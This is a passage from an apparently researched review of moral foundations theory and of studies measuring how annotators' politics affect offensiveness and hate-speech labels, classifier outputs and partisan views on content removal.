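The sermon result is relevant to moderation because crude moderation systems also rely on word lists. Counting "authority" words can't distinguish a defence of authority from an attack on it.

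### Later tests

Participants in the first three studies had chosen to visit a research website, and Graham and colleagues cautioned that the exact size of the differences might not hold for the general population. In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled 89 samples with 33,804 participants and compared them with 192,870 people from YourMorals.org. The basic pattern appeared in both, but Young (2021) reported in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?* that the effects were around twice as large in the website data as in the independent samples. People who fill in moral surveys for fun are probably more interested in politics than most, and hold stronger views.

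Young also reports that conservative women valued care about as much as liberal women did, so conservative men accounted for the political gap. An annotation project that recorded annotators' politics but not their gender could miss this pattern.

Klein and colleagues retested the 2009 finding in Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which laboratories around the world reran 28 published psychology studies. Atari and colleagues count the result as a successful replication.

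*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) is the newest large analysis, though its search for studies ended in 2020. It pools 46 studies with 96,851 participants from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Liberals or left-wingers again scored higher on care and fairness, and conservatives or right-wingers scored higher on the other three foundations. Castilla-Estévez describes the correlations as quite similar to those in the mostly American and international samples that Kivikangas and colleagues pooled.

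The differences between left and right also varied widely from sample to sample. The average correlation between right-wing politics and loyalty was 0.28, but the spread between samples implies about 95% of populations would fall between 0 and 0.52. For care, the average was −0.15 and the equivalent range was about −0.41 to 0.12, so conservatives may score slightly higher on care in some places. The differences tended to be larger in individualistic cultures and smaller in samples that leaned conservative. A developer can't assume that a gap found among Americans applies to annotators in Kenya or the Philippines.

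### How much the two camps overlap

A correlation of 0.28 is the middle one of the five in size, and it is hard to picture. One way to picture it is to compare people one standard deviation to the right of the political average, who are further right than about 84% of the sample, with people equally far to the left. Assume that scores follow a bell curve. If r is the correlation, the groups' average loyalty scores lie 2r standard deviations apart, and the spread within each group is √(1 − r²). The gap measured against that spread is

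d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.56 / 0.96 ≈ 0.58.

The two bell curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), or 77%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below x. The same steps give the other rows of this table. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would score higher than one from the other group.

| Foundation | Correlation with right-wing politics | Overlap | Higher-scoring group wins |
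|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 88% | 59% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 80% | 64% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 77% | 66% |
| Sanctity | 0.36 | 70% | 71% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 67% | 72% |

A project that picked one person from each side and guessed that the right-winger cared more about loyalty would be wrong a third of the time. Politics accounts for only about 8% of the variation in loyalty scores (the square of the 0.28 correlation). The real overlap between the two sides is probably somewhat smaller than the overlap in their scores, because unreliable questions blur differences. If 60% of the variation in scores were genuine and the rest noise, the underlying correlation would be 0.28/√0.6 = 0.36 and the overlap would be 70%.

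This is reassuring about individual annotators but less so about large pools, which average out individual differences and keep the gap between the groups.

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* that people across the political spectrum exaggerate how far liberals and conservatives differ morally. Annotators who have to estimate how many people accept a rule could make the same mistake about their political opponents.

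### Two kinds of fairness

In the tables above, conservatives look less concerned about fairness than liberals. Some of that difference may come from the meaning of "fairness" used in the questions. Graham and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that conservatives might care more than liberals about some kinds of fairness.

Atari and colleagues revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to create the MFQ-2. It replaces fairness with two foundations: equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match effort or merit. One equality statement is "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." One proportionality statement is "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." The researchers used samples from several countries to cut 116 statements to 36, six for each foundation. They dropped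 the relevance questions because these lowered the scales' reliability.

In surveys of 3,902 people in 19 countries, the correlation between equality and proportionality was weak, averaging 0.21 and ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. It would be strongly negative if the two values were opposite ends of one scale, so many people evidently value both.

*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), published in March, describes a plan to survey about 1,200 Germans. Before collecting any data, the researchers committed to the predictions that conservatives will score higher on proportionality and liberals on equality, with correlations of at least 0.15 in each case.

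One annotator might write the rule of thumb that it is unfair for a boss to earn a hundred times more than a cleaner, and another that it is unfair to tax people who work hard. Both rules would get the fairness label in the Moral Integrity Corpus, so a count of foundation labels would show perfect agreement between annotators with opposing views of what is fair.

### Whether the questions work alike in every group

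A difference in scores reflects a difference in moral concerns only if the questions work the same way for both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and test it in three steps. First, the same questions should cluster together in each group, with the loyalty questions, for instance, forming their own set. Next, each question should be tied to its foundation equally strongly in both groups. Finally, people with equally strong concerns should give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. If this last condition fails, one group can score higher just because its members read a question differently or give high ratings more readily.

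The original questionnaire often fails these tests across cultures. Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States in which it failed at all three steps. They also describe a study of 27 countries by Iurino and Saucier (2020), which found the short version unsuitable for comparing them. By contrast, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) found the same five-part structure in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but Atari and colleagues object that this grouping combines very different countries.

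The MFQ-2 does better, with five of its six foundations meeting the usual standard for comparing averages between countries. Sanctity did not meet it. The most troublesome question is whether people should treat the human body like a temple, which a churchgoer might interpret differently from a keen runner. Most annotation projects compare groups within one country, which needs a separate check because this test compared countries.

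Research led by Don Davis and Kenneth Rice of Georgia State University found that moral foundations theory does not replicate well among Black people in the United States, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. *Remapping the foundations of morality*, a re-examination of the structure of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, notes that the meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues found correlations close to zero between foundations and politics in Black samples. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics did not differ at all.

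This may be because the moral questions work differently for Black respondents, or because the words "liberal" and "conservative" do not divide them along moral lines. Either way, a project that balances its pool by asking annotators whether they are liberal or conservative may balance the moral outlook of its White annotators without doing so for its Black annotators.

Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that the left-right pattern appears in dozens of countries and with several different instruments, which would be odd if it were only an artefact of wording. But the size of the pattern may still depend on the instrument. Castilla-Estévez found larger political differences on four of the five foundations with the standard questionnaire than with other scales.

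### Political content in the questions

A correlation between politics and moral scores means less if some of the moral questions are really political. In the 2009 version, one of the four statements for each foundation was about government policy. One fairness statement was "In the fight against terrorism, some people's rights will have to be violated," and disagreeing with it raised a person's fairness score. One authority statement was that men and women have different roles to play in society. American liberals and conservatives could probably have answered these based on their party's positions.

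The loyalty results fit this suspicion. The coefficient for politics was 0.11 with the relevance questions, which avoid partisan topics, and 0.67 with the statements. But the loyalty statements had very low internal consistency, with a reliability of 0.24 where 0.70 is the usual minimum, so it isn't clear what they measured.

Political wording can't be the whole explanation, because authority and sanctity had coefficients of nearly 0.4 even with the relevance questions. Supporters also cite Koleva and colleagues (2012), who found that the foundations help to predict people's positions on disputed issues after allowing for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a question about chastity should help to predict views on sexual issues whether or not anything deeper connects them.

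The revised questionnaire still has this problem. All six of its equality statements are about equal shares of money, resources or rewards, so a left-wing respondent who agrees with them may be expressing a view on economic policy as much as a moral concern.

If the gap between liberals and conservatives in these surveys comes mostly from politically worded questions, liberal and conservative annotators should disagree mainly about posts on taxes, policing or immigration, and should label a quarrel between neighbours in much the same way. If the gap reflects moral differences that extend beyond politics, they should also disagree about posts such as a teenager's insults to a grandparent.

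### Which comes first

Moral foundations theorists generally suppose that moral intuitions draw people towards the left or the right. In 2009, Graham and colleagues left open the possibility that people instead choose a side first and then take on its moral concerns.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, surveyed the same people more than once to test whether moral foundations shape ideology or the reverse. People's ideology predicted their later moral foundation scores, but their foundation scores did not predict their later ideology. The researchers concluded that people use moral foundations to justify political beliefs they already hold.

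On the website of *The Righteous Mind*, his book about the theory, Haidt complained that one critical paper had used "extremely poor" measures with only two questions per foundation, and said that he and his colleagues would endorse no fewer than 20 questions in total. Short scales are a particular problem in studies over time. A noisy score predicts later outcomes poorly even when what it measures is a real cause, so if ideology is measured more reliably than morality, ideology will tend to look like the cause. This objection only weakens the evidence against the theory. It doesn't show that morality comes before ideology, and surveys taken at a single moment can't show that either.

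Whether ideology or moral intuition comes first matters most for annotation when a text mentions a party or a politician. If ideology comes first, annotators should label the same insult differently depending on the target's party, and will supply a moral reason to match. If intuition comes first, the target's party should matter less than what the insult says. Researchers could test this by swapping the politicians' names in the same text.

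### Harm and who is vulnerable

Kurt Gray and colleagues reject the idea of separate foundations. Schein and Gray (2015), in *The Unifying Moral Dyad*, argue that everyone judges an act by comparing it with one template, in which someone deliberately hurts a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. On this view, loyalty and sanctity are names for kinds of perceived harm, and earlier research greatly exaggerated the moral distance between liberals and conservatives.

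Gray and colleagues have since traced political disagreement to different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Liberals tend to see some people as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives see people as more equally vulnerable. Someone who sees police officers as vulnerable will judge an attack on them more harshly than someone who sees them as powerful.

Moral foundations theorists answer with cases that seem to have no victim. Graham and colleagues cite research from India, Brazil and the United States in which less Westernized people treated food, sex and clothing as moral matters even when nobody was harmed. Gray's side can respond that "nobody was harmed" is the researcher's description, and that respondents may well see harm to a family, a soul or a community. But if any objection can count as perceived harm, it is hard to say what evidence would count against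 Gray's theory.

The survey results don't decide between the two accounts. In Study 1, the tendency to put care and fairness above the binding foundations was far stronger than the political differences in that tendency. This fits Gray's account, but the fact that the differences exist fits Haidt's. For *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments* (2013), Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues had 100 experts assess how 40 influential people had affected each foundation, and then collected judgements of those people from 177 liberal and conservative American professors, among others. The two sides relied on common foundations, at least when judging particular people.

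The two accounts predict different things about annotators. In the example of the chatbot that smokes marijuana, moral foundations theory implies that a conservative who writes that breaking the law is wrong is expressing a concern for authority that a liberal feels less strongly. According to Gray's account, both annotators are thinking about harm, and the conservative sees more of it, perhaps to the smoker's family or neighbourhood. The foundation label would then record a disagreement about consequences as a clash of values. Asking annotators who gets hurt, and how badly, would help to distinguish the two accounts. If Gray is right, liberals and conservatives who give the same answer should also give the post similar labels.

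### From stated values to judgements of texts

Graham and colleagues described relevance ratings as "self-theories about moral judgment". People can say that loyalty matters to them and then ignore it when they read a post about a footballer changing clubs. The ratings also don't cover most of what an annotator has to judge, such as whether a remark is a joke or whether a slur is being quoted.

Stated values have some bearing on particular judgements. *Moral Foundations Predict Perceptions of Moral Permissibility*, a study of American university students, used foundation scores to predict how acceptable they found breaches of COVID-19 rules. The students showed the familiar political pattern, with coefficients of 0.30 for the binding foundations and −0.16 for the individualizing ones. Forced choices may reveal more than ratings. In *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that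 predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024), a task that made people trade one foundation against another explained more variance than the standard questionnaire.

By a rough calculation, the gap between left and right in objections to a post depends heavily on how closely loyalty scores track people's reactions to it. If annotators object whenever their concern for loyalty is above average, the correlation of 0.28 implies that 61.5% of the right-leaning group described earlier would object, against 38.5% of the left-leaning group. That gap of 23 points is not far from the 30 in the invented example. If loyalty scores instead correlate only 0.3 with reactions to the post, and politics affects those reactions in no other way, the gap shrinks to about 7 points.

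The 0.3 figure is a guess, and the right value will differ from post to post. The gap could also exceed 23 points if a post names a party and annotators react to that.

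## Studies of how annotators' politics affect their labels

Since 2021, several teams have directly measured the gap between liberal and conservative annotators by asking for their politics and having all of them judge the same posts. Most of these studies used American crowd workers and posts in English. Nearly all asked for labels such as "offensive" or "hate speech", so the results are less informative about rules of thumb.

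### Which posts each side objects to

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies. In the first, 641 Americans, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 hand-picked posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, including one whose writer dislikes Black doctors. Five contained harmless swearing, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. The other five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained neither swearing nor prejudice.

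Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (r = −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (r = 0.17). Political leaning was not significantly correlated with how offensive people found the posts in African American English. Conservatives were slightly more likely to call those posts racist, but the correlation (r = 0.08) fell just short of significance.

Whether liberal or conservative annotators are stricter depends on the post. If a platform replaced its liberal annotators with conservative ones, the new annotators would probably flag more posts for swearing and fewer for racial prejudice. The total number of flagged posts might hardly change, so checking only the total could miss this shift.

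Some of the annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their politics did. How offensive they found the anti-Black posts correlated at −0.51 with their scores on a scale of racist beliefs and at 0.45 with believing that hate speech does harm. Political leaning may partly be a rough stand-in for such beliefs. If so, balancing a pool of annotators by party would only roughly balance their beliefs.

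The second study more closely resembled how engineers build a dataset. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators for each post: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators. This time conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive (a coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21). Unlike those in the first study, these posts could contain swearing or slurs, which may explain part of the difference in results. On posts containing one reclaimed slur, the coefficient for racism was 0.47.

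In the second study, racist beliefs were still a significant or nearly significant predictor for anti-Black posts, but political leaning was not. That study had far fewer people and could have missed a real effect, but the −0.37 comes from five hand-picked posts and is a poor estimate of the typical political difference.

In a study of misogyny, right-leaning annotators labelled tweets as hate speech more often than left-leaning annotators did. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) had 109 American workers judge tweets from a set of 140 relating to seven public figures. Right-leaning workers tagged 41.5% of the tweets they judged as hate speech, compared with 28.9% for left-leaning workers. In a second round, workers chose between five kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech", and the figures rose to 68.1% for right-leaning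 workers and 45.4% for left-leaning workers.

One possible reason is what psychologists call benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection. Workers who scored higher on it tagged more tweets (a correlation of 0.48), and it may be more common on the right. Careless work could also produce this pattern. Someone clicking at random would tag half the tweets in the first round and five sixths in the second, so a few more careless workers on the right would widen the gap in this way. The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

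Hettiachchi and colleagues also report that left-leaning workers were more accurate, matching the expert labels 70.3% of the time in the first round, compared with 62.6% for right-leaning workers. But the experts, who were three of the researchers, had marked only 50 of the 140 tweets as hate speech. A worker who tagged nothing would have scored about 64%, so some of left-leaning workers' advantage may come from tagging fewer tweets.

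Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had American workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Workers further to the right applied the label "hate speech" slightly more often (a correlation of about 0.14) and "speculation" less often. The definition of hate speech included false statements that damage someone's reputation, so an attack on a candidate could count. With only 34 workers, one or two unusual people could account for a correlation that small.

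### Agreement within and between parties

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, compared how Democrats, Republicans and Independents, as groups, rated 2,310 YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these comments, 600 contained the word "gun", 600 contained "abortion", and the rest were on any topic. About 20 Americans rated each comment, including at least six from each group. The researchers needed these quotas because the 117 people in their pilot, which had none, were 66% Democrats and 23% Republicans.

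They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by luck. If p₀ is the share of comments on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two groups each call half of the comments offensive. They would agree on 50% by chance, so if they agree on 67%, kappa is 0.17/0.50 = 0.34. As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if both groups call 90% of comments harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.

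The table compares the majority verdict of each party's annotators.

| Parties compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The general comments fit the pattern for swearing that Sap and colleagues found. Republicans marked 94% of those containing a common swear word as offensive, and Democrats marked 88%.

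Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that disagreement worsens on sensitive issues. The abortion figures do look political, since Independents agreed with Republicans while Democrats agreed with neither. The gun figures are harder to interpret because kappa was near zero for all three pairs. If Republicans and Democrats had objected to opposite comments, their kappa would be well below zero. The near-zero values more likely reflect noise, or that nearly all the comments got the same verdict.

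The researchers also asked each annotator to predict how offensive members of the other parties would find a comment. The figures below are for general comments.

| Whose reactions | Predicted by | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.38 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.46 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.35 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.37 |
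| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 |

Republicans' predictions of Democrats' opinions matched those opinions only slightly better (0.38) than Republicans' own opinions did (0.34). Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans themselves. A panel without Republicans could therefore agree on what offends Republicans and still be wrong.

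Annotators also often found a comment offensive without wanting it banned. Democrats and Republicans each thought that 23% of the general comments they found offensive should not be allowed on social media, and Independents thought the same of 17%.

Differences between parties are hard to interpret without knowing how much members of the same party disagree. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalysing the news comments along with 5,000 comments from an older toxicity dataset. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle many raters who each label only some of the texts. In each cell, the first figure is agreement between members of the same party, and the second is their agreement with everyone outside the party.

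| Party | News comments | Toxicity dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.27 |

Republican annotators agreed with non-Republicans slightly more than with one another. If half the news comments were offensive, two Democrats would agree about 59% of the time, and a Democrat and a non-Democrat about 57%. Individuals differ so much that party has little visible effect on how often they agree.

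These figures also give a rough baseline for the kappa of 0.34 between Republicans and Democrats. If members of a party agree with one another at level α, the average ratings of two six-person panels from that party should correlate at 6α/(1 + 5α), which is 0.56 for Democrats and 0.49 for Republicans. Turning the averages into majority verdicts loses information and leaves a kappa of roughly 0.38 for Democrats and 0.33 for Republicans. Two panels from the same party might therefore disagree nearly as much as panels from opposing parties. The true baseline for general comments is probably somewhat higher, because the α values include comments on guns and abortion, on which annotators agreed less.

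Annotators can also be offended by comments that attack the party they oppose. One comment, which predicted that abortions would soon count as COVID deaths and ended with "Fricking Dems", offended 78% of the Republicans who rated it and 66% of the Democrats. Only a handful of people from each party rated any one comment, so the gap may be due to chance.

### Moral values across eight regions

If liberals and conservatives label posts differently because they have different moral concerns, measuring those concerns might predict their labels better than asking about their politics. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight cultural regions each rate 40 social media comments on a five-point scale. The participants then filled in the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

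People in Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest offensiveness ratings on average, and people in Oceania and the region including China and Japan gave the lowest. But region accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country for another 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%.

Care and sanctity helped explain the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and those who scored one point above it on sanctity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. Both effects are small on a five-point scale.

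Davani and colleagues did not analyse political leaning, but their results suggest why its overall effect on ratings could be close to zero. In the surveys that Castilla-Estévez pooled, right-wing politics correlated at −0.15 with care and 0.36 with sanctity. Multiplying each correlation by that foundation's effect on the ratings gives −0.15 × 0.14 = −0.021 for care and 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.018 for sanctity. If scores on the two foundations are about equally spread out, the left's greater concern for care and the right's greater concern for sanctity almost cancel. This estimate is rough because the two effects come from separate analyses and the political correlations come from other samples. The effects would also not cancel on a post that violates only one of the two foundations, such as a joke about a religious ritual.

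Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in this group but did not disappear. This is consistent with Röttger and colleagues' finding that a short definition does little to make annotators agree.

### From labels to classifiers

Political differences in annotators' labels affect users only if they persist in the models trained on those labels. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news stories, describes separate models trained on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. The models agreed with one another more than annotators of different politics did, but political differences remained. This pattern is consistent with training averaging the annotators' labels.

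Weerasooriya and colleagues looked at a broader kind of disagreement by running nine classifiers on three million comments from the same news channels. They trained eight themselves, each on a different public dataset of offensive or hateful posts, and the ninth was Detoxify, an open model. Fleiss' kappa across the nine was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the channel. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the classifiers, and only 0.03% by all nine. For about 17.5%, exactly one classifier flagged the comment, so a platform using any of the other eight would have left it up.

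Differences between the datasets could explain this without politics. They came from different platforms and used different definitions, and the share of offensive examples in the training data ranged from 9% to 83%. A platform's choice of dataset may well affect its verdicts more than the annotators' politics does. The majority verdict of the nine classifiers was also slightly closer to that of Republicans (a kappa of 0.23) than to that of Democrats (0.19) or Independents (0.17), which would be unexpected if liberal annotators had tilted them all. These are small models of an older type, and newer systems may behave differently.

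Sap and colleagues compared the ratings of different groups of annotators with toxicity scores from Perspective API, a commercial system, for the same 571 posts. On anti-Black posts, the system's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 18. The researchers call the comparison a pilot study. It grouped annotators by racist beliefs rather than by politics, so it isn't evidence that the system's scores matched conservatives' ratings more closely than liberals'.

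Some results for African American English were statistically stronger. Perspective API's scores followed women's racism ratings more closely than men's (a difference of 0.22), and followed the ratings of people with traditional values more closely than those of others (0.10). Davani and colleagues later found that agreement between the system and a person was slightly higher when the person cared more about preventing harm, rising by 0.027 for each extra point on the care scale. These comparisons do not place the system clearly on the left or the right.

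As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running. Jigsaw says on its *Perspective API* page that the service will end after December 31 because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

### Annotators compared with texts

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), the newest large analysis, found a much smaller role for politics than Sap and colleagues did. It reanalysed four English datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful posts, testing the effects of annotators' traits, hundreds of text features, such as the number of slurs or negative words, and combinations of the two. The models also allowed for some annotators being harsher than others and some posts being worse than others. Because some of the thousands of possible effects could appear by chance, the analysis shrank small and uncertain effects towards zero and counted only those that still clearly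 differed from zero.

In two of the datasets, POPQUORN (a collection of Reddit comments) and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator trait survived by itself. Features of the text accounted for five of the seven surviving effects in POPQUORN and 11 of the 15 in the hate speech corpus. Politics mattered in the hate speech corpus in combination with age. Older strong conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones, while older strong liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. The political gap was therefore widest among older annotators, and averaging over all ages could hide it.

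Text features were less prominent in the other two datasets. In the data that Davani and colleagues had collected, care remained a predictor in both halves of the annotator pool. In the toxicity dataset that Pandita and colleagues sampled, the only annotator characteristics that remained predictors in all three subsets were whether people were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. These answers predict a toxicity rating well but explain little, because they are almost the same judgement as the rating itself.

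*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that ethnicity and gender are consistent sources of polarised toxicity labels, while the effect of age varies between datasets. These findings concern posts that split annotators into camps, so they are compatible with those of Maurer and colleagues. A trait can matter for such posts and still have almost no effect across a whole dataset.

### Why the studies differ

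The political differences reported so far are on different scales, but the table gives a sense of their size.

| Study | Texts | Political difference | Stricter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, first study | 5 anti-Black posts | Correlation of 0.37 | Liberals |
| Sap and colleagues, first study | 5 posts with swearing | Correlation of 0.17 | Conservatives |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 270 posts in African American English | Coefficient of 0.14 | Conservatives |
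| Hettiachchi and colleagues, first round | Tweets checked for misogyny | 12.6 percentage points | Right-leaning workers |
| Wang and colleagues | Election posts checked for hate speech | Correlation of about 0.14 | Right-leaning workers |
| Maurer and colleagues | Large mixed datasets | No consistent effect of politics alone | Neither |

The largest of these, a correlation of 0.37, corresponds to a gap of about 31 points between people one standard deviation to the left and right of the political average, calculated the same way as for the loyalty scores. This is about the size of the invented 30-point gap between liberals and conservatives. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 14 points.

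Sap and colleagues correlated politics with each person's average rating of five posts, which reduces noise, but a platform labels posts one at a time. If a person's ratings of any two anti-Black posts correlate at 0.3, which is a guess, the correlation between politics and the rating of a single post falls to 0.37 × √((1 + 4 × 0.3)/5) ≈ 0.25, and the gap falls to about 20 points. Replacing a pool of annotators that is 75% liberal with an evenly split one would then change about 5% of verdicts on such posts, assuming as before that support for the label is spread evenly from none to full.

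Even that may be too high for these five posts, which most people disliked. White annotators rated their offensiveness 3.59 out of 5 on average, and Black annotators rated it 3.85. If liberals and conservatives both rate a post above the platform's threshold, the difference between their ratings doesn't change the moderation decision.

Much of the difference between the studies comes from the choice of texts. Sap and colleagues chose posts that each had one contentious quality, while large datasets mix many kinds of post, so opposite political effects can cancel out. Maurer and colleagues looked for combinations of politics and text features, but many of those features were counts of particular kinds of words. The largest political difference in the table was for the anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' first study, which contained no slurs. Word counts could easily miss a difference of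 that kind, because they would have trouble distinguishing a complaint about the lack of a white history month from an ordinary remark about the calendar.

Instructions also affect how people label. Sap and colleagues wanted annotators' own opinions, while many datasets come with definitions for annotators to apply. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other crowd workers, most of whom put the instructions ahead of their own views because a client can refuse to pay. One said of hate speech tasks that "you follow the rules" even when you disagree with them. But in the same researchers' labelling study, the gap between workers with different politics was larger in the second round, which had more detailed guidance. The answer options probably contributed to this. The second round had five ways to say yes and one to say no, and workers of all politics tagged 59% of tweets, up from 36%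 in the first round.

The studies also differ in their statistical methods. Fifty ratings from one conservative are mostly evidence about that person, and an analysis that treats them as fifty independent pieces of evidence about conservatives will find effects too easily. Maurer and colleagues suggest this is one reason an earlier analysis of POPQUORN found effects of annotator traits and theirs did not. Sap and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each person's ratings in their first study and allowing for differences between annotators in their second. They also corrected for testing many relationships at once, though in the first study only for those they hadn't predicted. Maurer and colleagues were much stricter and acknowledge that their approach is cautious, so an effect that didn't pass their test may still exist but be small.

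Annotators' politics probably has a small effect on their labels for most posts and a moderate effect for some, especially posts about race. There is little evidence for the moderate effect, and nearly all of it comes from the United States.

### Labels on rules of thumb

The closest evidence on rules of thumb comes from *Social Chemistry 101*, in which Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. Workers in states that had voted more Democratic over the last four national elections expected slightly more people to agree with a rule (coefficient 0.05) and with its judgement of the action (0.08). They also reported slightly more cultural pressure about the action (0.02). Gender had a larger effect than politics on both estimates of agreement.

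Classifying workers by how their state votes counts a conservative in California as a Democrat, so measuring each worker's own politics might have shown larger differences. The researchers found no political difference in how good or bad workers rated an action, but those ratings don't record the workers' own opinions.

These workers labelled existing rules. None of the studies described here has tested whether liberals and conservatives write different rules of thumb about the same text, although Ziems and colleagues collected the data needed to test this.

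## What users of different parties want removed, and what platforms have removed

People can find a post offensive without wanting a platform to remove it, as Weerasooriya and colleagues found with news comments. Some users who object to a removal think the post was harmless, while others think it was bad but would have left it up. Annotators who label posts "offensive" judge only whether a post is bad, so the platform still has to decide what to do about it.

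### Which hate speech to remove, and how much

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) asked 3,357 Americans what they would do about hate speech if they ran a social media platform. Each participant read four descriptions of a user's posts and decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account. The researchers randomly varied four details to estimate the effect of each: the group attacked, the user's party, the user's position in society, and the severity of the language, from criticism to incitement.

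Participants removed posts targeting Black people in 60.4% of cases, Jews in 58.6%, Palestinians in 54.8% and White people in 54.6%. Democrats and Republicans both prioritized removing posts that attacked Black people and Jews over posts that attacked White people. Democrats also prioritized posts attacking Palestinians over those attacking White people, but Republicans did not. Neither party was more lenient toward its own side.

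The parties mainly disagreed about how much to remove. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act in most comparisons. The gap was smallest (4.1 points) for deactivating accounts that had only criticised a group and largest (24.9 points) for removing dehumanising posts. Democrats were also more willing than Republicans to remove attacks on White people, so the gap can't come only from each party protecting the groups associated with it.

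Solomon and colleagues therefore describe the Republican preference for free speech as relatively principled. They also cite evidence that more racially prejudiced people are more likely to invoke free speech when the subject is race, and accept that the distinction may matter little to a Black user who wants anti-Black posts removed.

Each party also misjudged the other, much as annotators do when they predict what offends their political opponents. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on White people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove them.

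If the parties rank posts in the same order, a platform could use one set of scores for everyone, and the political dispute would be about the threshold for removal. But participants in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues read descriptions that included how severe the language was. Annotators have to judge severity from the post itself, and Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated actual anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did. Democrats and Republicans may agree that dehumanizing posts should be removed first and still disagree about which posts are dehumanizing. The agreement that Solomon and colleagues found is therefore more useful for writing a policy than for labelling examples.

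### Disagreement about facts and about removal

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested three explanations for the partisan disagreement over removing false news. Democrats and Republicans may disagree about what is false (a fact gap), protect falsehoods that help their own party (party promotion), or disagree about whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all (a preference gap).

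In the summer of 2021, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a representative American panel each saw two false headlines, one favouring their own party and one favouring the other. They were told that fact-checkers had established that both were false.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
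| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Republicans were equally willing to remove a headline whichever party it helped. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that favoured Republicans and 64% of those that favoured Democrats, so they showed some preference for their own party. Among Democrats who accepted that the headlines were false, this difference fell from 11 percentage points to 7, according to The Conversation's *It's not just about facts*.

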